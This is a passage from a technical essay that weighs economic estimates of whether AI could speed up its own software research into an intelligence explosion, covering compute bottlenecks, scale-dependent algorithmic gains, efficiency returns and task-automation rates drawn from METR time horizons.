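Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The relevant price is that of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than pay because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without such experiments. This version gave a σ_K of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers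 add nothing without extra experiments.

Efficiency gains don't help in the second version, so ε in the third condition is zero. Suppose the largest training run takes 300 units of compute and the laboratory has 100 units for research, enough for a third of a frontier-sized experiment. If better algorithms double training efficiency, the same 300 units produce a more advanced model. Testing an idea at the new frontier still takes 300 units, so the laboratory still has enough compute for only a third of an experiment. It could run twice as many experiments at the old level of performance, but these would test ideas on models it had already surpassed.

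Random error is too small to explain the gap between 2.58 and −0.10, so the answer depends on which version describes research better. Neither version has good data behind it. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, although that number is the main input in the second version. It also makes research compute, which the equation is supposed to explain, a fixed fraction of training compute, which the second version adds as a control. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. If raw compute were the right measure, as the first version assumes, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed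 the result, but the result changed completely.

### The share of compute that experiments use

Other evidence suggests that experiments use far more compute than Whitfill and Wu assumed. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's reported total compute spending in 2024 with the estimated cost of the final training runs for its released models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the comparison showed that final runs took about 10% of the company's research and development compute and experiments took the other 90%. They add that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found similar ratios for Chinese companies.

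Nine to one is 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu used. If the ratio was nine to one in every year, the error would be constant and their estimates of σ_K would not change. The category is also very broad, because Denain and Wu include synthetic data and models that companies train but never release, as well as tests of new ideas.

On these figures, a laboratory can gain only a limited amount by moving chips into experiments. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 56% of OpenAI's compute went to training and experiments. If 90% of that was for experiments, then experiments already used about half of the company's chips. Moving all the remaining chips would only double the compute for experiments, and would leave none to run AI researchers.

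Ho and Whitfill turned the importance of compute into an adjustment to the returns to research. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar spent on chips adds as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. An input's share of spending then approximates its elasticity. They put the compute share of research spending at about two thirds. At OpenAI since late 2022, compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and staff at about 0.85 (2.3-fold), while training efficiency in the field grew at about 1.1 (threefold). The returns are the growth of efficiency divided by the weighted growth of the inputs:

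r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This assumes that both inputs keep growing. In a software intelligence explosion only labour grows, so if σ_K is one, each doubling of labour adds only a third of a doubling to research input. The returns fall by a factor of three, to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, had central values above one, but the same adjustment brings those below one too.

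The adjustment is so severe because it assumes that the number of useful experiments a chip can run never improves. If each doubling of AI labour instead comes with e doublings of useful experiments, the adjusted return at σ_K = 1 is r × (1/3 + 2e/3). The table applies this formula to Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 and Chan and colleagues' 1.39, treating both as returns to all research inputs together.

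| Unadjusted return | Return if experiments don't improve (σ_K = 1) | e needed for an explosion, σ_K = 1 | e needed, σ_K below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

With a return of 1.07, the chips' yield of useful experiments has to rise almost as fast as the number of AI researchers they can run. If σ_K is well above one, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, that yield doesn't have to rise at all.

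### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they would improve enough. Its reasoning is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, which would put e at about one. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, e is zero because experiments have to keep up with the frontier. If useful experiments have to grow at half the proportional rate of frontier models, e is 0.5 and both returns in the table stay below one.

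One of Forethought's two reasons why experiments may not have to keep up is that researchers could learn to extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute. Whitfill and Wu's equations include this possibility as a multiplier on the number of useful experiments. A laboratory that can predict large-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size has a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed multiplier doesn't change their conclusion, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation to change it.

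The other reason comes from the past decade, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential, and it did not. This is good evidence against a strict version of the bottleneck, but research staff and training runs both grew throughout, so it doesn't test progress on fixed compute.

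Forethought also asks how fast progress could become with unlimited AI labour and today's compute. If σ_K is below one, the speed of progress has a maximum, which depends on σ_K and on the weight of compute in research. Forethought gives labour and compute equal weight. The last column shows the maximum recalculated with Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for compute.

| σ_K | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, two thirds compute |
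|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

With an elasticity of about 0.7, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make progress at most six times as fast. Forethought finds any maximum below ten implausible and is doubtful about anything below 30. With so much labour, a laboratory could optimise every part of its software, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, while a washing machine factory has no equivalent options. Forethought concludes that σ_K most likely lies between 0.83 and one. With the higher weight on compute, the same judgement about speed implies a σ_K of at least 0.89.

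This argument relies on intuition about the maximum speed, but the economic estimates are not much better. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one.

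Substitution also tends to be easier in the long run, because firms find ways to use the input they have most of. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in this way within weeks. Forethought gives an extreme example, which it tentatively credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A laboratory with infinitely many AI researchers could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labour can in principle replace experiments. But AI researchers also run on chips, and a chip does arithmetic vastly faster directly than by simulating a researcher doing it. This kind of substitution would therefore waste chips when the stock of them is fixed.

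Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. It expects compute to have little effect early in an explosion and possibly a large effect later, as a σ_K slightly below one would imply.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if the improvements found at small scale are also the ones that matter at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was true of past progress. An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one improvement at a time in small models and measured how much more compute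 the models then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one because their benefits overlap.

They then trained two kinds of model at a range of sizes: the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design that it replaced. The error rate (above a minimum that no model can beat) fell with compute, C, as

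transformer: error ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error ∝ C^(−0.067)

The transformer's error falls faster, so its efficiency advantage grows with scale. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level that the trend in training compute among notable models reached by 2023. At that scale, the total gain since the LSTM was 3,360-fold. The switch to an early form of transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7. Both gains depend on the amount of compute, and together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

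The total is very uncertain, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to almost 36,000. The more important finding, that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, held in all of these variations. The results may even understate the role of scale, because Gundlach and colleagues counted the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with scale.

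Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how scale dependence could stall an explosion:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here capability means how good the trained model is, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T stays at 1,000. As A rises from 100 to 1,000, capability rises from 100,000 to a million, just as it would if software and compute multiplied. Once A passes 1,000, capability stays at T², or a million, however much research the AI does, because the laboratory's training runs are too small to exploit better algorithms.

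Under the same formula, past data could make algorithmic progress look faster than it was. Suppose A is already far above T and nobody discovers anything new. If training compute triples, capability rises ninefold. Anyone who assumes that capability equals A × T will attribute a threefold gain to compute and another to better algorithms, though the algorithms did not change. Estimates of the returns to research that rely on such figures would then be too high for a world with fixed compute. This also weakens Forethought's historical argument, since larger training runs may have produced some of the progress that continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

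Forethought's notes on the subject roughly estimate the difference, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, training efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which is otherwise optimistic about the feedback loop, accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute. It concludes that this would halve r and "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving would reduce Chan and colleagues' r from 1.39 to 0.70 and Tadepalli's from 1.07 to 0.54.

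Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. The two main changes in Gundlach and colleagues' study suggest that the problem varies a lot from one idea to another. The transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest comparisons, so a careful small test would have favoured it. The better balance between model size and data improved efficiency very little at around 10^20 operations and much more beyond that, so a laboratory limited to smaller runs could easily have dismissed it.

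### Research aimed at small scale

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to scale up, an example of what economists call directed technical change. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small training run, and they had limited ability to test methods that need far more compute than they had. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have different incentives, and its AI researchers could look for ways to get more from training runs that those chips can support.

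The NanoGPT speedrun provides some support. Its contributors cut the training time of one small model more than 20-fold in about two years on the same number of chips, which is faster than the 13-month doubling time implies. But the contest started from an old design, so part of the gain probably came from methods that others had already developed. The speedrun also involved only a small model, and it isn't known whether the same effort could make today's largest training runs produce much better AI researchers.

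A software intelligence explosion would also start from today's compute or more, not from 10^18 operations. Forethought's notes argue that scale dependence could therefore raise the estimated chance of an explosion as well as lower it. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, the set available at 10^27 operations may be richer than earlier ones, and researchers may have explored little of it. This is a reason to trust extrapolations from the past less, not to expect faster progress. The new set could produce a large burst of progress, but a laboratory with fixed compute would have only that set to explore.

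### Training time and data

Training limits the feedback loop because it takes time as well as compute. Eth and Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months, though they think workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, the fourth doubling of A takes two months and later ones take less, so several doublings would soon occur during a single training run. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, although runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile.

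A laboratory can use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs, but that leaves less for improving its models. Suppose a run takes 120 days and the laboratory divides its gains evenly between speed and quality. A hundredfold gain in training efficiency then cuts the run to 12 days and leaves a tenfold gain for the model. Splitting the gains this way would make the conditions for an explosion harder to meet. Some improvements need no new training run. For example, code that runs an existing model with less compute can let the laboratory run more AI researchers.

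Forethought considers data a less serious obstacle to acceleration. Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less compute and data a model needs for the same performance, so extrapolating them doesn't assume a growing supply of data, and a laboratory can reuse the same data in many experiments. Data quality is more of a problem. Companies have improved their data by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations, but once AI surpasses those experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. AI also learned today's research methods from an enormous amount of human writing about them, and there will be no such material on the methods it invents.

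Forethought expects these problems to slow every step by roughly the same proportion, and would be surprised if they made an explosion take more than twice as long. In the growth equation, a constant proportional slowdown lowers δ, which sets the timescale, but doesn't change λ or β. The argument fails if better data becomes harder to make with each step, because that would raise β. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. If so, part of the measured returns to research came from human expertise that AI will eventually use up. Making replacement data will also take compute that could otherwise run AI researchers or experiments, because AI would have to think at length to produce examples better than its usual work.

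## Whether AI is becoming efficient fast enough

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires efficiency returns, r_E = λη/β, to be above one. Researchers can't estimate the three parameters separately from the data, so Tadepalli rewrites r_E as the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of the input to AI research, both of which they can estimate.

### Turning the condition into a ratio

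Let g_R be the growth rate of research output and g_A that of the technology level, A. Growing research output pushes g_A up by a proportion λg_R each year, and harder ideas push it down by βg_A. When g_A is constant, the two effects must cancel:

λ g_R = β g_A

Efficiency grows η times as fast as A, at the rate g_ν = ηg_A, so

r_E = λη/β = g_ν / g_R

These are continuous growth rates, in log points a year. A rate of 0.69 means doubling every year, and 1.10 means tripling. Tadepalli's central values are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research input, so

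r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research would then make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to sustain the next doubling. When Tadepalli varies both rates over their plausible ranges, 95% of the results for r_E fall between 0.45 and 2.52, and 56% are above one.

The cancellation holds only if growth was steady, so a hiring boom can invalidate it. Suppose λ, β and η are all one, so the true return is one, and the research workforce's growth rate rises from 0.40 to 0.86 a year. Two years later, efficiency growth has risen from 0.40 to only about 0.71. The ratio of efficiency growth to workforce growth is then 0.83, which understates the true return. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the same ratio, think steady growth is a reasonable approximation for the past because algorithmic progress has been smooth. They don't expect it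 to hold once AI speeds up its own development.

### Efficiency measured through prices

The ideal data would show how much less inference compute AI needs each year to do the same work, but companies rarely publish this. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) infers it from prices instead. It takes the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and late 2025 and multiplies them by the number of tokens each model used on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, to get the cost of a full run. It then estimates how fast that cost fell for models with the same score.

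To keep profit margins from affecting the result, they separately analyzed open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should hold prices close to running costs. They also dropped any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Excluding the contribution of cheaper hardware, it fell 3.22-fold a year (1.17 log points), with a 90% interval from 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold.

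The hardware adjustment looks slightly too large. It removes a 30% annual fall in the cost of a calculation, but the cited trend is a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which lowers that cost by only 23%. Using 23% would make the result 3.54-fold and raise Tadepalli's r_E from 1.07 to 1.12.

The choice of models matters much more. With all 72 open-weight observations instead of only the 35 on the frontier, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given score rose by about 18% a year, though the interval also includes a substantial fall. The frontier is the better guide because a laboratory would run the cheapest model that meets its needs. Still, the estimate changes sign depending on the sample, which makes it a weak basis for half of the calculation.

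The result also depends on how difficult the work is. Among all models, open and closed, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. With the same hardware adjustment, r_E would be about 3.6 in the highest range and 0.2 in the lowest. Tasks that AI has just learned probably resemble the highest range, but as AI takes over more of the research, a growing share of its tasks will be ones it learned long ago.

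### Why raw price falls are misleading

Some published figures are much larger. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study, by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Taken at face value, even the 9-fold figure would put r_E at about 2.6.

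These prices fell partly because chips got cheaper, which wouldn't help a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and partly because companies cut their margins. Prices per token also don't account for the growing length of AI reasoning. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses five times as many, the cost of an answer only halves. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the cost of the whole benchmark run.

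Their adjustments do not remove another source of savings. Developers can lower a model's inference costs by using more compute in training, either to train a small model for longer than usual or to train it on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute roughly 10-fold. Training compute for frontier models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If developers of open models had matched that pace and used all of the growth to reduce inference costs, those costs would have fallen by 2.1- to 4.5-fold a year, a range that includes the whole 3.22-fold gain. They surely used much of the growth to build better models instead, so the true contribution is smaller, but nobody has subtracted it. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could make this trade only by taking compute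 from something else.

Reaching record scores is getting more expensive, even as the price of a fixed score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the hardest research tasks always need the newest and most expensive models, the number of automated researchers able to do them may grow much more slowly than r_E suggests.

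### Three estimates from training

Because the price data are thin, Tadepalli gives them only half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates of training efficiency. Those estimates cover about a decade and measure compute directly, but they don't measure running costs.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Growth per year (log points) | r_E from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
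| Inference prices | Score on GPQA Diamond | 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute | Accuracy at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computer vision | Accuracy at classifying images | From 2012 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Scale-independent gains | Accuracy at predicting text, without changes that help more at larger scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The pretraining figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The method assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given time. In Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence, lead author Anson Ho calls this assumption clearly false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true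 growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

In computer vision, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, halved every nine months. The 95% interval for this estimate is 4 to 25 months.

The lowest figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues' 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, which excludes the two changes whose benefits grow with training compute.

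The 0.09 figure is too low as a measure of progress on fixed compute. It leaves out the switch to transformers, which helped even small models and so would have benefited a laboratory that never bought another chip. It also leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, because Gundlach and colleagues considered the available estimates of those gains too uncertain. They put the total gain at small scale, from all sources, at less than 100-fold. Over 11 years, that is at most 0.42 a year, which would still leave r_E below 0.5.

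### Higher and more recent estimates

Other work on training efficiency points to much faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one capability scale and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year, or 1.79 log points. Two other methods in the paper gave estimates of 10-fold and 20-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold figure and adds that researchers have found similar factors for inference efficiency and cost, though over a shorter period.

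In the February 2026 review, Ho's best guess is that training efficiency rises tenfold a year (2.30 log points), with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate covers all of training, including the later stages that teach models to reason. If inference efficiency rose as quickly, r_E would be 2.7, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.5.

The efficiency of running AI may not rise as quickly as the efficiency of training it. Under Forethought's conversion between the two, a tenfold annual gain in training efficiency becomes a 3.2- to 10-fold gain in running efficiency, which gives an r_E between 1.3 and 2.7. The sixfold estimate gives an r_E between 1.0 and 2.1.

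Some of the measured progress also relies on compute that the estimates don't count. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute. Efficiency estimates usually count only the 3%, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to train the large model too. Ho also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train and scored much higher on a test of general knowledge. This comparison implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

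Direct measurements of running efficiency are lower. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, an early, provisional analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, put the gain at 3- to 10-fold a year, and their later paper put it near the bottom of that range. That paper compares its result with an experimental study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. But that gain took about two years, so it comes to 1.8-fold a year, or 0.57 log points, which gives an r_E of 0.66.

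The most recent figure is from November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The ratio is again about 1.8. It doesn't closely match efficiency as the model defines it, because some of the difference probably comes from newer chips with better memory, and the ratio probably leaves out savings from smaller models that do the same work. Still, it suggests that gains in how well chips run a given model are not fast enough by themselves.

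### Averaging estimates that disagree

With Tadepalli's weights, the four estimates in the table average 0.92. Tadepalli also averages the widths of their error ranges, which gives a 95% range from 0.42 to 2.02. The scale-independent estimate came without an error range, so Tadepalli borrows one for it.

This method ignores how far apart the sources are. If four surveys each had a two-point margin of error, the pooled margin would also be two points, even if one survey put a candidate at 10% and the others at 50%. Here, the estimate of 0.09 gets a sixth of the weight, but the pooled distribution would produce a value that low only a few times in a billion draws.

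An alternative is to treat the weights as the chance that each source measures the right quantity. One draw in six would then come from the distribution around 0.09, and the lower end of the 95% range would fall from 0.42 to about 0.07. But the chance that r_E exceeds one would hardly change. With research input growing at 0.86, it is about 57% in the pooled version and 58% in the alternative. The low estimate already makes an explosion less likely in the pooled version by lowering the average. Without it, the average would be 1.08 and r_E would be 1.26. Pooling therefore has little effect on the odds that r_E exceeds one, but it hides a sizeable chance that efficiency is improving far too slowly.

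None of this accounts for the possibility that all four sources' estimates are too low. Ho's best guess of 2.30 also lies outside the pooled range, on the other side.

### How fast research input has grown

Tadepalli estimates the denominator from staff numbers. OpenAI's staff has grown at 0.85 log points a year since late 2022, and Davidson and colleagues report growth of about 140% a year across AI laboratories, or 0.88 log points. The central value of 0.86 lies between them. Both figures count employees, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that growth in employees isn't necessarily growth in researchers. If the companies mostly hired sales and support staff, research input grew more slowly and r_E is higher.

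The numerator and denominator also cover different periods. The price data start in 2024 and the three training estimates start in 2012, but the staff figures cover the hiring boom after ChatGPT. Dividing a decade of efficiency gains by staff growth during that boom probably understates the returns. Leaving out everyone who works elsewhere probably does too, since laboratories use ideas from universities and each other. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. With that denominator, r_E would be 4.4. This is probably too high, because frontier laboratories made many of the recent gains and their staff grew much faster than the sector's.

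Counting experiments as an input has the opposite effect. Ho and Whitfill's weighted average of compute and staff grows at 1.15 a year, which lowers r_E to 0.80, even before any penalty for holding experiment compute fixed. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the upper end of the range for research input and 0.86 as the central value. The lower end, 0.64, is the same proportional distance below 0.86.

| Efficiency growth | r_E if research input grows at 0.64 | At 0.86 | At 1.15 |
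|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.42 (1.5-fold a year) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Middle: 0.92 (2.5-fold) | 1.44 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| High: 2.02 (7.5-fold) | 3.16 | 2.35 | 1.76 |

The choice of denominator matters only in the middle row. The condition fails with all three denominators at the low rate of efficiency growth and holds with all three at the high rate.

Staff numbers can stand in for research input only while AI does a small share of the work, so they will soon stop being a usable measure, if they haven't already. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, which is an annual rate of 9.2 log points. If such inference averaged 5% of research spending over that period, it would have added about 0.46 log points to the annual growth of research input. Anyone who divided 2026's efficiency gains by staff growth alone would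 then mistake the effect of a much larger AI workforce for better returns to research.

### Other estimates of the returns

Several other groups have estimated the returns to software research, mostly from training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought report on the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion bases its estimate on computer vision. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses computer chess. The ranges below are not strictly comparable, since some are formal intervals and others are judgements.

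| Source | Central estimate | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Inference and training efficiency, against laboratory staff |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | None given | Training efficiency of language models, against staff and compute |
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Efficiency in several areas of AI, against research input |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Efficiency in computer vision |
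| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Progress in computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Training efficiency of language models, against published papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Efficiency in computer vision, against published papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | None given | Training efficiency of language models, against OpenAI's staff and compute |

The central estimates cluster around one, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share data. Most of the estimates for language models rely on the finding that training efficiency triples each year, and they differ mainly in the denominator, the growth in research inputs. Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for language models use much the same rate of progress. The estimate is 1.89 when inputs are measured by the number of papers, and 0.96 when they are measured by OpenAI's staff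 and compute, which grew faster.

The chess estimate is the lowest, and it has the best data on output, because chess programs have yearly ratings while the other fields have only an average trend. But chess programs play one game with fixed rules, and their designers may run out of improvements sooner than the developers of general AI systems.

If training efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Ho now believes, the returns based on the older figure should roughly double, raising Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 to 2.0. But Ho considers an explosion less likely than before writing the review, because much of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs rather than research. If progress on constant training compute is only half as fast, as Forethought thinks possible, the 2.0 would fall to about 1.0.

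## Whether AI is taking over research tasks fast enough

The capability condition in Tadepalli's model depends on how quickly the human-only share of research tasks shrinks. The steady-growth argument that turned efficiency returns into a ratio also gives

capability returns: r_C = g_α / ((1−σ) g_R)

where g_α is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and g_R is the growth rate of research input. At Tadepalli's central values for σ and g_R, 0.61 and 0.86, the condition holds if the human-only share falls by more than 28% a year. If research needed its tasks in fixed proportions (σ = 0), the share would have to fall by more than 58% a year.

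Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore estimates how fast AI is taking over these tasks indirectly, from the length of the tasks AI can complete and how work is divided between short and long tasks.

### From task length to automated share

METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and succeed less often on the ones that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon is 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 model and 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

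Tadepalli needs four assumptions to turn a horizon into an automated share:

1. A single number, the time a human expert needs, captures how difficult a task is for AI.
2. AI can perform every task shorter than its horizon and no task longer than it.
3. Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes, so a ten-hour task matters as much as ten one-hour tasks.
4. Above four hours, the hours of work follow a Pareto distribution, in which the amount of work in tasks longer than T falls as a fixed power of T.

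The human-only share is then

1 − α = S × (h / 4 hours)^(−k)

where h is the horizon, S is the share of work in tasks longer than four hours, and the tail index, k, measures how quickly work thins out as tasks get longer. Doubling the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k). At Tadepalli's central value of k = 1.31, this is 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, however long the horizon already is. Tasks longer than four hours hold 74% of the hours in the data. The formula therefore leaves 74% of the work to people at a horizon of four hours, 30% at eight, 12% at 16 and 5% at 32.

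Real models have no sharp cut-off in the length of tasks they can complete, but this matters little here because the calculation uses only the horizon's growth rate. Tadepalli notes that the horizons for 50% and 80% success double at the same pace.

### The baseline estimate

Under these assumptions, the human-only share shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon, g_h. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli therefore keeps only the share that came from better software, s:

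r_C = k s g_h / ((1−σ) g_R) = 1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The horizon's growth rate comes from METR's finding that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli bases the tail index on the 96 tasks in METR's suite that take at least about a minute and whose lengths come from timed human attempts. The software share comes from a study by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The growth of research input is the same laboratory staff growth as in the efficiency estimate.

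Tadepalli takes a σ of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation. Two other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 and 0.67. All three values are based on data from the wider economy. The calculation uses a range of 0 to 0.83 for σ.

With r_C at 3.45, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the human ceiling on research about 11-fold. A twofold rise in the ceiling would be enough. The next table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

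| Change from the baseline | r_C |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Research input grows at 1.15 instead of 0.86 | 2.6 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days, the 2019–2025 trend | 2.3 |
| Software share of 0.31, the low end of its range | 2.3 |
| σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value | 1.9 |
| k = 0.52, the low end of its range | 1.4 |
| σ = 0 | 1.35 |
| k = 0.52 and σ = 0 | 0.5 |

No single change within these ranges brings r_C below one, but two together can. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs at once, 95% of the results lie between 0.60 and 8.22, and 85% are above one. The median is 2.01, well below the baseline, because the baseline uses central values of σ and k that are high in their ranges. The midpoint of the range for σ is about 0.42, and the midpoint for k, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.99. The median is a more cautious summary than the baseline, since there is little reason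 to favour the higher values.

### A tail index from fifteen tasks

Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5. METR's suite contains longer tasks. METR puts 31 at eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of those under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, which Tadepalli leaves out. The data therefore don't cover projects that take weeks or months, which AI would have to take over last.

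The cut-off at 18.5 hours also biases the index. Tadepalli's estimator takes the logarithm of each long task's length relative to four hours, averages these logarithms with more weight on longer tasks, and divides one by the result. Suppose that work did not thin out between 4 and 18.5 hours, so that each 10% increase in task length covered the same number of hours of work, and the suite stopped there. The average would be half of ln(18.5/4), or 0.77, and the estimator would give k = 1.31, the same as the baseline value. The fifteen tasks therefore don't show whether the tail thins out quickly or is flat and cut short by METR's choice of tasks.

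A true Pareto tail would also give about the same index wherever the fit started. In METR's suite, the index more than doubles when the fit starts at four hours instead of one, as it would if the tail were cut off.

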